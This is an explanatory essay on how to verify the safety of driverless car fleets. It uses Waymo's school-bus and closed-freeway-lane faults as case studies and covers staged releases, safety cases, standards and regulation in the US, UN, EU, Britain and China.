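Suppose an old version drove 100 million miles without a certain kind of serious event, which limits the event's rate to about 0.03 per million miles. The new version drives differently in 0.5% of miles. For those miles to add no more than another 0.03 events per million miles overall, the rate within them must be below 6 per million. Showing this takes 500,000 event-free miles of changed driving. Engineers could find that many miles in 100 million miles of recordings and would need to simulate only those.

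The comparison works only until the two versions drive differently, after which engineers need a closed-loop simulator for the rest of the scene. The logs also contain only the conditions in which the fleet has driven, so logs from July will include few school buses.

### Releasing to a few cars first

In a staged release, the developer installs the new version on a small share of the fleet, compares its record with the old version's, and expands the release if nothing looks wrong. Under the zero-event rule used for fleet targets, it takes about 3 million miles without an event to show that the event's rate is below one per million miles.

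The table compares a driverless fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, about what Waymo has reported, with a fleet of a million cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week. It also shows how many failures each fleet would have in a day if a fault in the new version caused one every 100,000 miles.

| Share of cars updated | Current fleet: time to drive 3 million miles | Current fleet: failures a day | Million cars: time to drive 3 million miles | Million cars: failures a day |
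|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 weeks | 0.06 | 50 hours | 14 |
| 5% | 15 weeks | 0.3 | 10 hours | 71 |
| 25% | 3 weeks | 1.4 | 2 hours | 357 |
| 100% | 5 days | 6 | 30 minutes | 1,429 |

If 5% of the current fleet received the update, another update might arrive before staff had finished measuring this one. In the larger fleet, 5% of the cars could drive enough miles to measure the fault in ten hours, but if staff took a day to notice it and stop the release, 71 failures would already have happened. The larger fleet should therefore start with a smaller share. In a week, 3,000 cars, or 0.3% of that fleet, would drive 3 million miles.

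A full week is also better than ten hours because it includes more kinds of driving. Ten hours on a Saturday would include no school run, and even a full week might have no rain. A release plan therefore needs to set a minimum number of encounters with each important condition as well as a minimum mileage.

Milder events can show sooner whether an update is harmful. If hard braking occurs once in 100,000 miles, the updated 5% of the current fleet should brake hard about 10 times in five weeks. Stopping the release at 16 or more events would block a harmless update about 5% of the time and an update that doubles the rate about 84% of the time. The comparison is fair only if the updated cars drive in the same cities and at the same hours as the others, so the developer should choose them at random.

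Supervised fleets can also collect miles quickly. If Tesla's 1.74 million FSD subscribers each drove 5,000 miles a year with the system on, an update released to 5% of them would cover 3 million miles in about two and a half days. Some of those miles would be event-free only because a driver took over, so the developer has to count takeovers as well. After an update, drivers who have learned where the old version needs close watching may relax in places where the new one fails.

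### The update that made cars pass school buses

Waymo's driverless software has a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo issued a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it deployed the release widely in mid-September. Waymo later told NHTSA that the software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

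The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average, in which case a test of the prediction model alone would have made the release look like an improvement. Finding the fault required testing the whole system in front of a stopped school bus. Waymo has not said whether it ran such a test, or how many school buses were in the recordings it used to check the release. Most American schools are closed for much of the summer, so recent drives would have included few school buses.

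A staged release could easily have missed the fault too. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week across the whole fleet. Waymo has not published its release stages, but if 5% of the cars had run the new version for four weeks beforehand, we would expect about 0.3 citations, with a 71% chance of none.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers connected the event with the fault only later. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that a Waymo car failed to remain stopped for a school bus in Atlanta on the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the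 prompt.

In October Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing stopped school buses at a higher rate. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to issue a hotfix, a repair released outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

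Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last repair, and nobody was hit. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. A fleet of a million with the same fault and the same delay would have received about 3,900 citations.

The staged repair also made the early complaints hard to interpret. Austin's school district complained of 19 violations, including five after Waymo's 5 November letter about its software updates. But some cars did not receive the hotfix until 17 November, so those five may have involved the old software. Only each car's software version number could show whether they did. In an NHTSA email on 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it had a suitable fix.

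Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company believed its updated cars were better than human drivers at avoiding this, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Violations after the repair

Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally. The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, even though Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

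One of them had a different cause. On 12 January an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

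The hotfix may have worked as designed in this case, since the car did stop and wait. A regression test in which the simulated assistant always answered correctly would not have revealed the problem. Engineers would have to include wrong answers and check that the car remained stopped for as long as it detected an extended stop arm.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

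Most of the incidents happened after the repair, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, whereas about 35 school weeks passed between the end of the repair and the query. If the two periods had equal numbers of incidents, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. A majority after the repair therefore means only that the rate fell by less than that, if it fell at all. If the later incidents had all happened by mid-March, the second period would be only about 14 school weeks long, and the rate in those weeks would have fallen by little more than a third at best.

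These estimates assume that the cars met school buses equally often in both periods and that people were equally likely to report a violation. The second assumption is doubtful, because schools had begun to check their buses' camera footage for Waymo cars.

NHTSA needs to know the cause of each incident after the repair more than the total number. If cars were still moving off because their software classified them as being in the way, the repair failed. If the software misread the bus's lights or the cars received bad advice, the repair may have removed one cause and left others. Passengers and children are no safer in the second case, but engineers would need to fix a different fault.

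### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A year later, it allowed its driverless cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By then it had repaired the same kind of fault more than once.

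| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area enter lanes with active construction |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs a software repair and starts returning cars to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight more times |
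| 6 November | Waymo issues another update |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's freeway ban takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall without a final remedy |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, is the source for the events up to June. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

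The Bay Area cars had a different fault and drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. They either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding some other hazard. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which the sensible aim of staying out of another vehicle's way overrode a more important one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

The June repair improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and made more remote assistance available. These were reasonable precautions, but because Waymo made them together, nobody could tell which of them had worked, even if few incidents followed that summer.

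Rivers cites the new recall filing, which lists eight autumn entries up to 6 November and three on 9 November. Some reports date the last three, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, to 5 November, but the filing's date is more likely to be right. It also fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), which on 17 November placed the Burlingame entries in the previous week.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo designed its 6 November update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". That could mean routing cars away from known closures, which would not help with a closure missing from the map. It is also unclear whether the three cars had received the update.

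California's DMV concluded that Waymo cars' repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a car that tried to pass a police traffic break on Highway 280. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

### Whether the June repair failed to generalise

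Engineers had 13 failures from April and May to learn from, and they could have fixed these without teaching the software to recognise closed lanes in general. Even if the 13 were a random sample of difficult closures, a new version that handled them all could still fail at up to 21% of difficult closures, at 95% confidence. The evidence was weaker still because engineers knew about the 13 when they designed the repair.

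The main alternative explanation is that conditions changed over the summer, as Waymo may have increased its freeway mileage or met different cone layouts. The vehicles may also have changed. The June recall covered only the fifth-generation driving system, because Waymo's other vehicles could not drive on freeways without a driver at the time, while the November recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations. The public accounts do not break down the eleven autumn entries by generation.

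A third possibility is that a later release partly undid the June repair, much as the August 2025 release exposed a fault in an older feature.

The timing could help to decide between these explanations. The published count for the autumn starts on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway trips resumed. If there were no entries during those 14 weeks, something probably changed. Even if the eleven autumn entries came from only three closures over 40 days, the same rate would have produced about seven such closures over those 14 weeks, and the chance of none would be less than one in 1,000. But Waymo may simply have started its review period on 1 October.

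Replaying the recordings in a closed-loop simulator would give a better answer.

| Recordings | Software version | If the car enters the closed lane | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring entries | October | The repair never worked, or a later release undid it | The repair still works for the spring closures |
| Autumn entries | June repair | The repair did not cover these closures | A later change to the software caused the entries |
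| Autumn entries, edited to use May's cone layout | October | The car fails even with a familiar layout | The autumn layout matters |

If the autumn layout matters, engineers should count how often it appeared in recordings made before June. It would point to distributional shift only if it was rare in those recordings. The engineers would have to repeat the tests with each generation's sensors.

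They should also count the closures that cars handled correctly. If cars entered 13 of 2,000 closures in the spring and 11 of 10,000 after the repair (both totals are invented), the failure rate fell by 83%. If they encountered 2,000 closures in each period, it fell by only 15%.

On the public evidence, I think the repair mostly failed to generalise. The June repair was meant to keep the cars out of lanes that crews had closed with cones, but they drove into such lanes again. According to Claims Journal, Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances, so the conditions may have been new. But crews can arrange cones in many ways, and a car has to handle most of them to be ready for freeways.

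The entries also came in clusters, with five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Better recognition is one remedy, but a faster one is to close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car detects unexpected cones, even though this causes some needless detours.

Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to California's freeways, according to Paoletto. It plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car. The published accounts give no pass mark. If the DMV wanted to be 95% sure that cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 closures, the cars would have to drive past about 30,000 closures without entering any. A hundred test cars could do that in a month if each drove past ten closures a night. If the specialist took over at a closure, Waymo would have to count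 it as a failure unless a simulation showed that the car would have stayed out.

### A repair that is hard to check on the road

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed the collision in which something briefly hid an officer from a car. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall, and it had also repaired the school-bus fault before filing that recall. A recall of a driverless fleet is often a public record of a change the company has already made, so any outside check comes after the repair.

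Testing this repair on the road would take a long time. Suppose the fleet passes 1,000 officer-directed intersections a week and something hides the officer at 20 of them. Showing that the cars go wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 such cases would take 3,000 of them, or nearly three years. Engineers can create such cases much faster in simulation by varying what hides the officer, for how long, and what the officer does next.

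They would also need to test how the repair interacts with other rules. Hogan asks what a car should do if an officer diverts it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive, a situation the freeway ban makes more likely. Hogan also asks what it should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer. Software that followed hand signals more reliably could make that problem worse.

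### Entering a new city

An operator entering a new city has the opposite problem of running familiar software on unfamiliar streets. Waymo starts with closed-course trials, then tests in phases on public roads. Operators commonly begin with a specialist in the driver's seat, then carry employees without one, and finally open the service to the public. Each step removes a protection, so a fault that the specialist would have corrected can affect passengers only after the specialist is no longer in the car.

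A new service drives too few miles to provide much evidence of its safety. Fifty cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week would need 60 weeks to cover 3 million miles. Operators therefore rely on their record elsewhere, and they can also use the method for comparing software versions. If 95% of the driving in the new city closely resembles driving the fleet has already done, the operator can concentrate its tests on the other 5%, which might include tram tracks, steep hills or a different kind of school bus.

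For that 5% to add less than one event per million miles overall, its event rate must be below 20 per million miles. Showing this takes 150,000 event-free miles in the unfamiliar conditions. Fifty test cars could drive that far in three weeks if they were sent to look for those conditions, or in 60 weeks if they drove around the city at random.

The calculation depends on who decides which conditions count as familiar. Held-out-city tests can expose differences that engineers did not expect, but a short test can miss conditions that are absent for most of the year. A three-week test of San Antonio in a dry month would have included no floods like the one that swept away an empty Waymo car. An operator can keep tight weather limits until its cars have driven through each season, with a specialist on board for the first storms.

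Changing one thing at a time makes the results easier to interpret. If a company enters a city with a new vehicle and a new software version, and hard braking doubles, it can't tell whether the city, the vehicle or the software is responsible. It could run the new version in a city it already serves and the old version in the new city, then run the new version in the new city once both had a good record. That would slow down an expansion to many cities in one year, and the combination could still fail in a way that neither test revealed. But if something went wrong, the company would have ruled out many of the possible causes.

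## Judging the safety case

Before a driverless fleet starts service, enters a new city or doubles in size, an assessor has to decide whether the test results, crash records and repairs justify the step. Developers usually present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor may work for a regulator, a certification company or a separate department of the developer.

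### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the taxi detects pedestrians in light rain". Evidence can be a test result, a record of driving on the road or an analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Ten thousand simulated rain tests without a missed pedestrian support the claim about light rain only if simulated rain affects the cameras much as real rain does, and this similarity also needs evidence.

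Engineers break a broad claim into smaller ones they can check. Hodge and colleagues describe starting with the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and working out what each learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, must do to meet them. Independent testers then check the component on data the developers did not use for training.

Doubts about the smaller claims add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of five claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. To be 95% sure of all five, the assessor may need to be 99% sure of each.

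The assessor should also look for defeaters, findings that would show a claim is false or its evidence irrelevant. A developer with millions of miles of driving can always find some good results, so a case that lists only supporting evidence is weak.

### Staying within proven conditions

One branch of a driverless taxi's safety case might be the claim that the taxi stays within conditions where it has been shown to be safe. This claim depends on five smaller ones.

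| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The operating limits permit only conditions with evidence of safety | A list linking each permitted condition, and each risky combination, to tests and miles driven | A permitted condition that nobody tested |
| The taxi or its operator recognises a limit in time | Miss rates and warning times, checked against independent records such as weather stations | Video of a taxi in dense fog, with no fog in its log |
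| The taxi then leaves or stops safely | Trials at each kind of limit, including with no mobile connection and with remote assistance overloaded | A taxi that parks in floodwater or waits in a live lane |
| Unfamiliar events within the limits rarely cause harm | Tests on held-out cities and events, and a falling share of failures of a new kind | New kinds of failure that keep appearing as fast as before |
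| All of this still holds for the current software, streets and number of cars | Comparisons between versions, and an emergency rehearsal at the planned fleet size | An update that changes how the taxi behaves at a limit, or a fleet that outgrows its remote staff |

A recall by the robotaxi company Zoox shows how one finding can defeat this branch. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) describes the defect, which Zoox reported to the US regulator in July 2026. Either Zoox's operating limits allowed heavy smoke, which the software could not reliably handle, or they excluded it and the software could not reliably recognise that it had left them. An assessor should ask for more than a successful smoke test after the repair, because the developer may have overlooked dust or steam for the same reason it overlooked smoke.

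Suppose the cars in a driverless fleet unexpectedly leave their operating limits once every 100,000 miles, fail to recognise 5% of these exits, and respond badly to 2% of the exits they do recognise. Waymo's 4,488 cars, at 50,000 miles a year each, would leave their limits about 2,240 times a year and handle about 155 of those exits wrongly. At the same rates and mileage, a fleet of a million would handle about 34,500 wrongly. An assessor given only percentages for this branch of the safety case would approve both fleets, so the assessor also needs a claim about the total number of exits handled wrongly.

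To be 95% confident that the taxis miss fewer than 5% of exits, the developer needs 59 exits in a row without a miss. It needs 59 for each of fog, smoke and floodwater, since a car that recognises one may not recognise another. If one exit in 100 involved smoke, Waymo's fleet would take more than two and a half years to encounter 59 smoke exits, so the developer would have to create smoky conditions on purpose.

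After approval, the assessor can attach a threshold to the same claim. For example, if the taxis miss 10 or more of the latest 100 exits, the operator must stop expanding and investigate. The taxis would reach this threshold about 3% of the time if their true miss rate were 5%, and about 94% of the time if it were 15%. The smaller fleet would reach 100 exits in about 16 days, and the million cars in under two hours. The rule works only if someone has an independent record of the exits.

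Engineers call a measure like this a safety performance indicator. In October 2026, the European Commission presented an analysis of possible indicators to a UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The analysis used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, compared with 83% for time to collision. Those are good scores, but driverless cars may crash in different ways from human drivers. Recognising a crash is also easier than showing that a fleet is becoming more dangerous.

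### Four voluntary standards

Developers can use four main standards to build a safety case. All four are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them, and none sets a crash rate that every system must meet.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from a working camera. It applies to both driver assistance and driverless cars. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of complete systems at levels 3 and 4. ISO publishes PAS and TS documents with less formal agreement than a full international standard.

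| Standard | Unknown conditions | Monitoring in use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | Plan field monitoring before release | Reassess the risk when the field data reveal a new hazard |
| UL 4600 | Work through long lists of possible hazards and argue about what the lists may have missed | Tie performance indicators to claims in the safety case | Analyse the effect of each change and update the case |
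| ISO/PAS 8800 | Check whether the data cover the inputs the AI will meet | Watch for inputs or performance that depart from what the developer assumed | Reassess the argument after new data or retraining |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Combine scenario tests, simulation and road driving across the operational design domain (ODD) | Collect field evidence about the whole system | Keep the safety evidence current through updates |

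ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to find the unknown hazards so that engineers can fix them. A pickup being towed backwards in Phoenix became a known hazard when two Waymo cars hit it. Following the standard cannot establish how many unknown hazards remain, so the assessor still needs a statistical argument.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves much of the detail to the developer. Abbaspour and colleagues try to supply it by linking each safety requirement for an AI component to a measurable property of the dataset and then to test evidence. If a developer's plan requires 5,000 images of pedestrians in smoke and the dataset contains 40, an assessor can find that gap without running the model. But having all 5,000 images would not prove that the model had learned from them, as in the earlier example of a traffic sign that was well represented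 in the data but not learned.

Following a standard is stronger evidence of a careful process than of a safe car, because the developer usually chooses the targets. UL 4600 comes closest to addressing this problem because it requires an assessor independent of the development team, but the assessor may work for the same company.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum on vehicle regulations, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty whose members write the agreed rules into their own law. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Neither set of rules covers level 2 driver assistance, which has its own regulation, UN Regulation 171.

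Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July gives members six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will fail if more than a fifth of members object. In June, UN News (2026) had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

The rules require automated driving to be at least as good as that of a competent human driver. They do not turn this into a single number, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as their central method. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a manufacturer must:

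- have a safety management system that authorities can audit
- show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
- submit a case with claims, arguments and evidence
- record safety data in each vehicle
- report "critical" and "significant" occurrences after the vehicles enter service.

At a WP.29 session in March, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely on management, the safety case and monitoring more than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This approach suits a system that will meet conditions nobody listed, since a developer can train for a fixed test. It also means two authorities could read the same case and reach different decisions. The drafters submitted guidance in November 2026 to make decisions more consistent.

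Several questions that matter for the worked branch remain open. In October, Britain asked what a car should do after it leaves its operational design domain, and suggested possible new requirements for how it performs when remote support does not arrive. San Francisco's blackout is a good argument for such requirements. Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decision or find its cause, and an assessor would struggle to test separately whether the system recognised a limit and how it responded.

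### How the United States approves a fleet

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without prior approval from NHTSA. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. Under a brake proposal from June 2026, for example, every car would have to stop within the required distance, but NHTSA called whether it brakes at the right moment "an independent question" (quoted in Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026).

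NHTSA has begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. US law requires safety standards to use objective terms and objective tests, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). A safety case depends partly on judgement, so the agency may find it hard to turn the UN's safety-case approach into a federal standard. The US voted for the UN rules, but they will not bind anyone there until the US writes its own version. If it cannot adopt them, it is expected to notify WP.29 and give the reason, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

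For now, federal control over a driverless fleet depends heavily on the vehicle's hardware. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and does not meet parts of eight standards, so the company needed an exemption. NHTSA (2026) granted one from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, about two weeks after its letter on the smoke recall. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year and must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road.

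The exemption comes with "operational authorizations", which NHTSA can change as the system develops or safety problems arise. This is the closest thing in federal practice to approving a fleet in stages. NHTSA could, for example, allow a fleet in one city and require a good record there before allowing it in a second.

Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, but Tesla certified that it meets every applicable standard. It therefore began commercial service in Austin on 3 September without an exemption or the cap that comes with one. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the basis for that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). The audit will examine whether Tesla was right to treat some standards as inapplicable. A fleet with ordinary controls needs no exemption, so a company could put a million such cars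 on the road without a federal decision about their driving software.

States fill part of the gap. California approves a driverless service's operational design domain (ODD), and its motor vehicle department can restrict the service within days, as it did with freeway driving. NHTSA can seek a recall, but its investigation into how Tesla's supervised system performs in glare and fog is still open after more than two years. The company itself can usually act fastest, if it chooses to.

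Supervised cars face even less scrutiny before sale. In March 2026, after investigating two fatal crashes, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for level 2 systems. By June NHTSA had not responded, according to Covington.

### The EU, Britain and China

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. At first these covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 of a type a year. An assessor should check the limit in the current consolidated text, dated 24 March 2026. Member states still decide where driverless services may run, and their authorities can restrict a vehicle that poses a serious risk.

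Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The government authorises each vehicle for stated locations and circumstances, and can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It planned to start issuing permits for pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and to launch the full system in the second half of 2027.

China combines national approval of vehicles with local permits for robotaxi services. Since 2021, national policy has barred companies from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. In January 2026, a Chinese delegate told the UN drafters that China's regulation builds on their draft, with more detailed provisions. The authorities can also act quickly. They suspended new licences after Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan.

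| System | Limit on number of cars | Tied to ODD | Approval of software updates | Who can restrict a fleet quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, self-certified vehicles | None | Not federally | None in advance | The company, or a state with permit powers |
| US, Zoox exemption | 2,500 a year | Through operational authorizations | NHTSA can revise the terms | NHTSA |
| California | No fixed limit | Yes | Not for every release | State motor vehicle department |
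| UN Regulation 185, once in force | None | Yes | For changes that affect the approval | National authorities |
| EU | Originally 1,500 of a type a year | Yes | For changes that affect the approval | National authorities |
| Britain, once fully in force | No fixed limit | Yes | Depends on the authorisation | National government |
| China | Can be set in local permits | Yes | Required for automated driving functions | Local and national authorities |

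None of these systems links the amount of evidence required directly to the number of cars. A cap of 2,500 or 1,500 cars limits the harm from a shared fault but sets no standard of evidence for exceeding it. Requiring approval for every software update could delay repairs. Waymo installed its school-bus repair within three weeks of deciding to issue it, and a slow approval could have left the faulty version on the road for longer. A better rule would let an operator tighten its operating limits immediately and release urgent repairs before they are reviewed, but require approval before any update that lets the cars drive in new conditions.

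### Who should check the case

In the US, NHTSA (2024) proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme in which applicants would obtain independent assessments of their safety cases and their conformance to industry standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the vote for UN rules that make a safety case compulsory.

The programme failed partly because it was voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a warning from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most applicants. Another industry group, the ACES Mobility Coalition, saw no meaningful safety benefit. The National Safety Council, a charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory. Commenters also raised concerns about the independent assessor,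 which NHTSA had considered essential.

Developers have good reasons to want to judge their own safety cases. Their engineers know the system best, and an outside assessor may need months to understand software that changes every few weeks. Few outsiders have the necessary skills, and many of the qualified ones have worked for the companies they would assess. Outside approval could also make managers feel less responsible for finding faults.

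The argument for independent review is that a developer has money at stake and controls most of the evidence. Tesla's late crash reports and the gaps in its crash data involved supervised cars, but a company running driverless cars could have the same problems. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on crash reports for supervised and driverless systems helped lead to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Some of those companies might have acted anyway, so the recalls suggest, but don't prove, that questions from outsiders help find faults.

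Outside checks can also support a developer's safety claims. The IIHS analysis of Waymo's injury crashes, for example, is more persuasive than another Waymo study would have been.

Appointing an independent adviser does not ensure that a safety case is properly checked. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, but the work had become an exercise in completing a document instead of finding hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and that QinetiQ had failed to check the work properly.

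On balance, a large driverless fleet needs an independent assessor who can do more than read the developer's safety case. The assessor should be able to choose recordings at random, rerun tests under changed conditions and see failures that the developer left out. The regulator should appoint the assessor, even if the developer pays, so that the assessor can write a critical report without losing the next contract.

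The cost objection also weakens as a fleet grows. If a thorough assessment cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would add about $2,200 per car for Waymo's present fleet but $10 per car for a fleet of a million. A small pilot with specialists on board could reasonably rely on an internal assessor, as long as the operator had to get an outside assessment before the fleet passed a set size.

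The US is not moving in that direction yet. NHTSA is updating its technical guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, and the proposed chapters include safety cases and remote assistance. The guidance will be voluntary. NHTSA is due to accept comments until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would direct NHTSA to write binding safety rules for automated vehicles.
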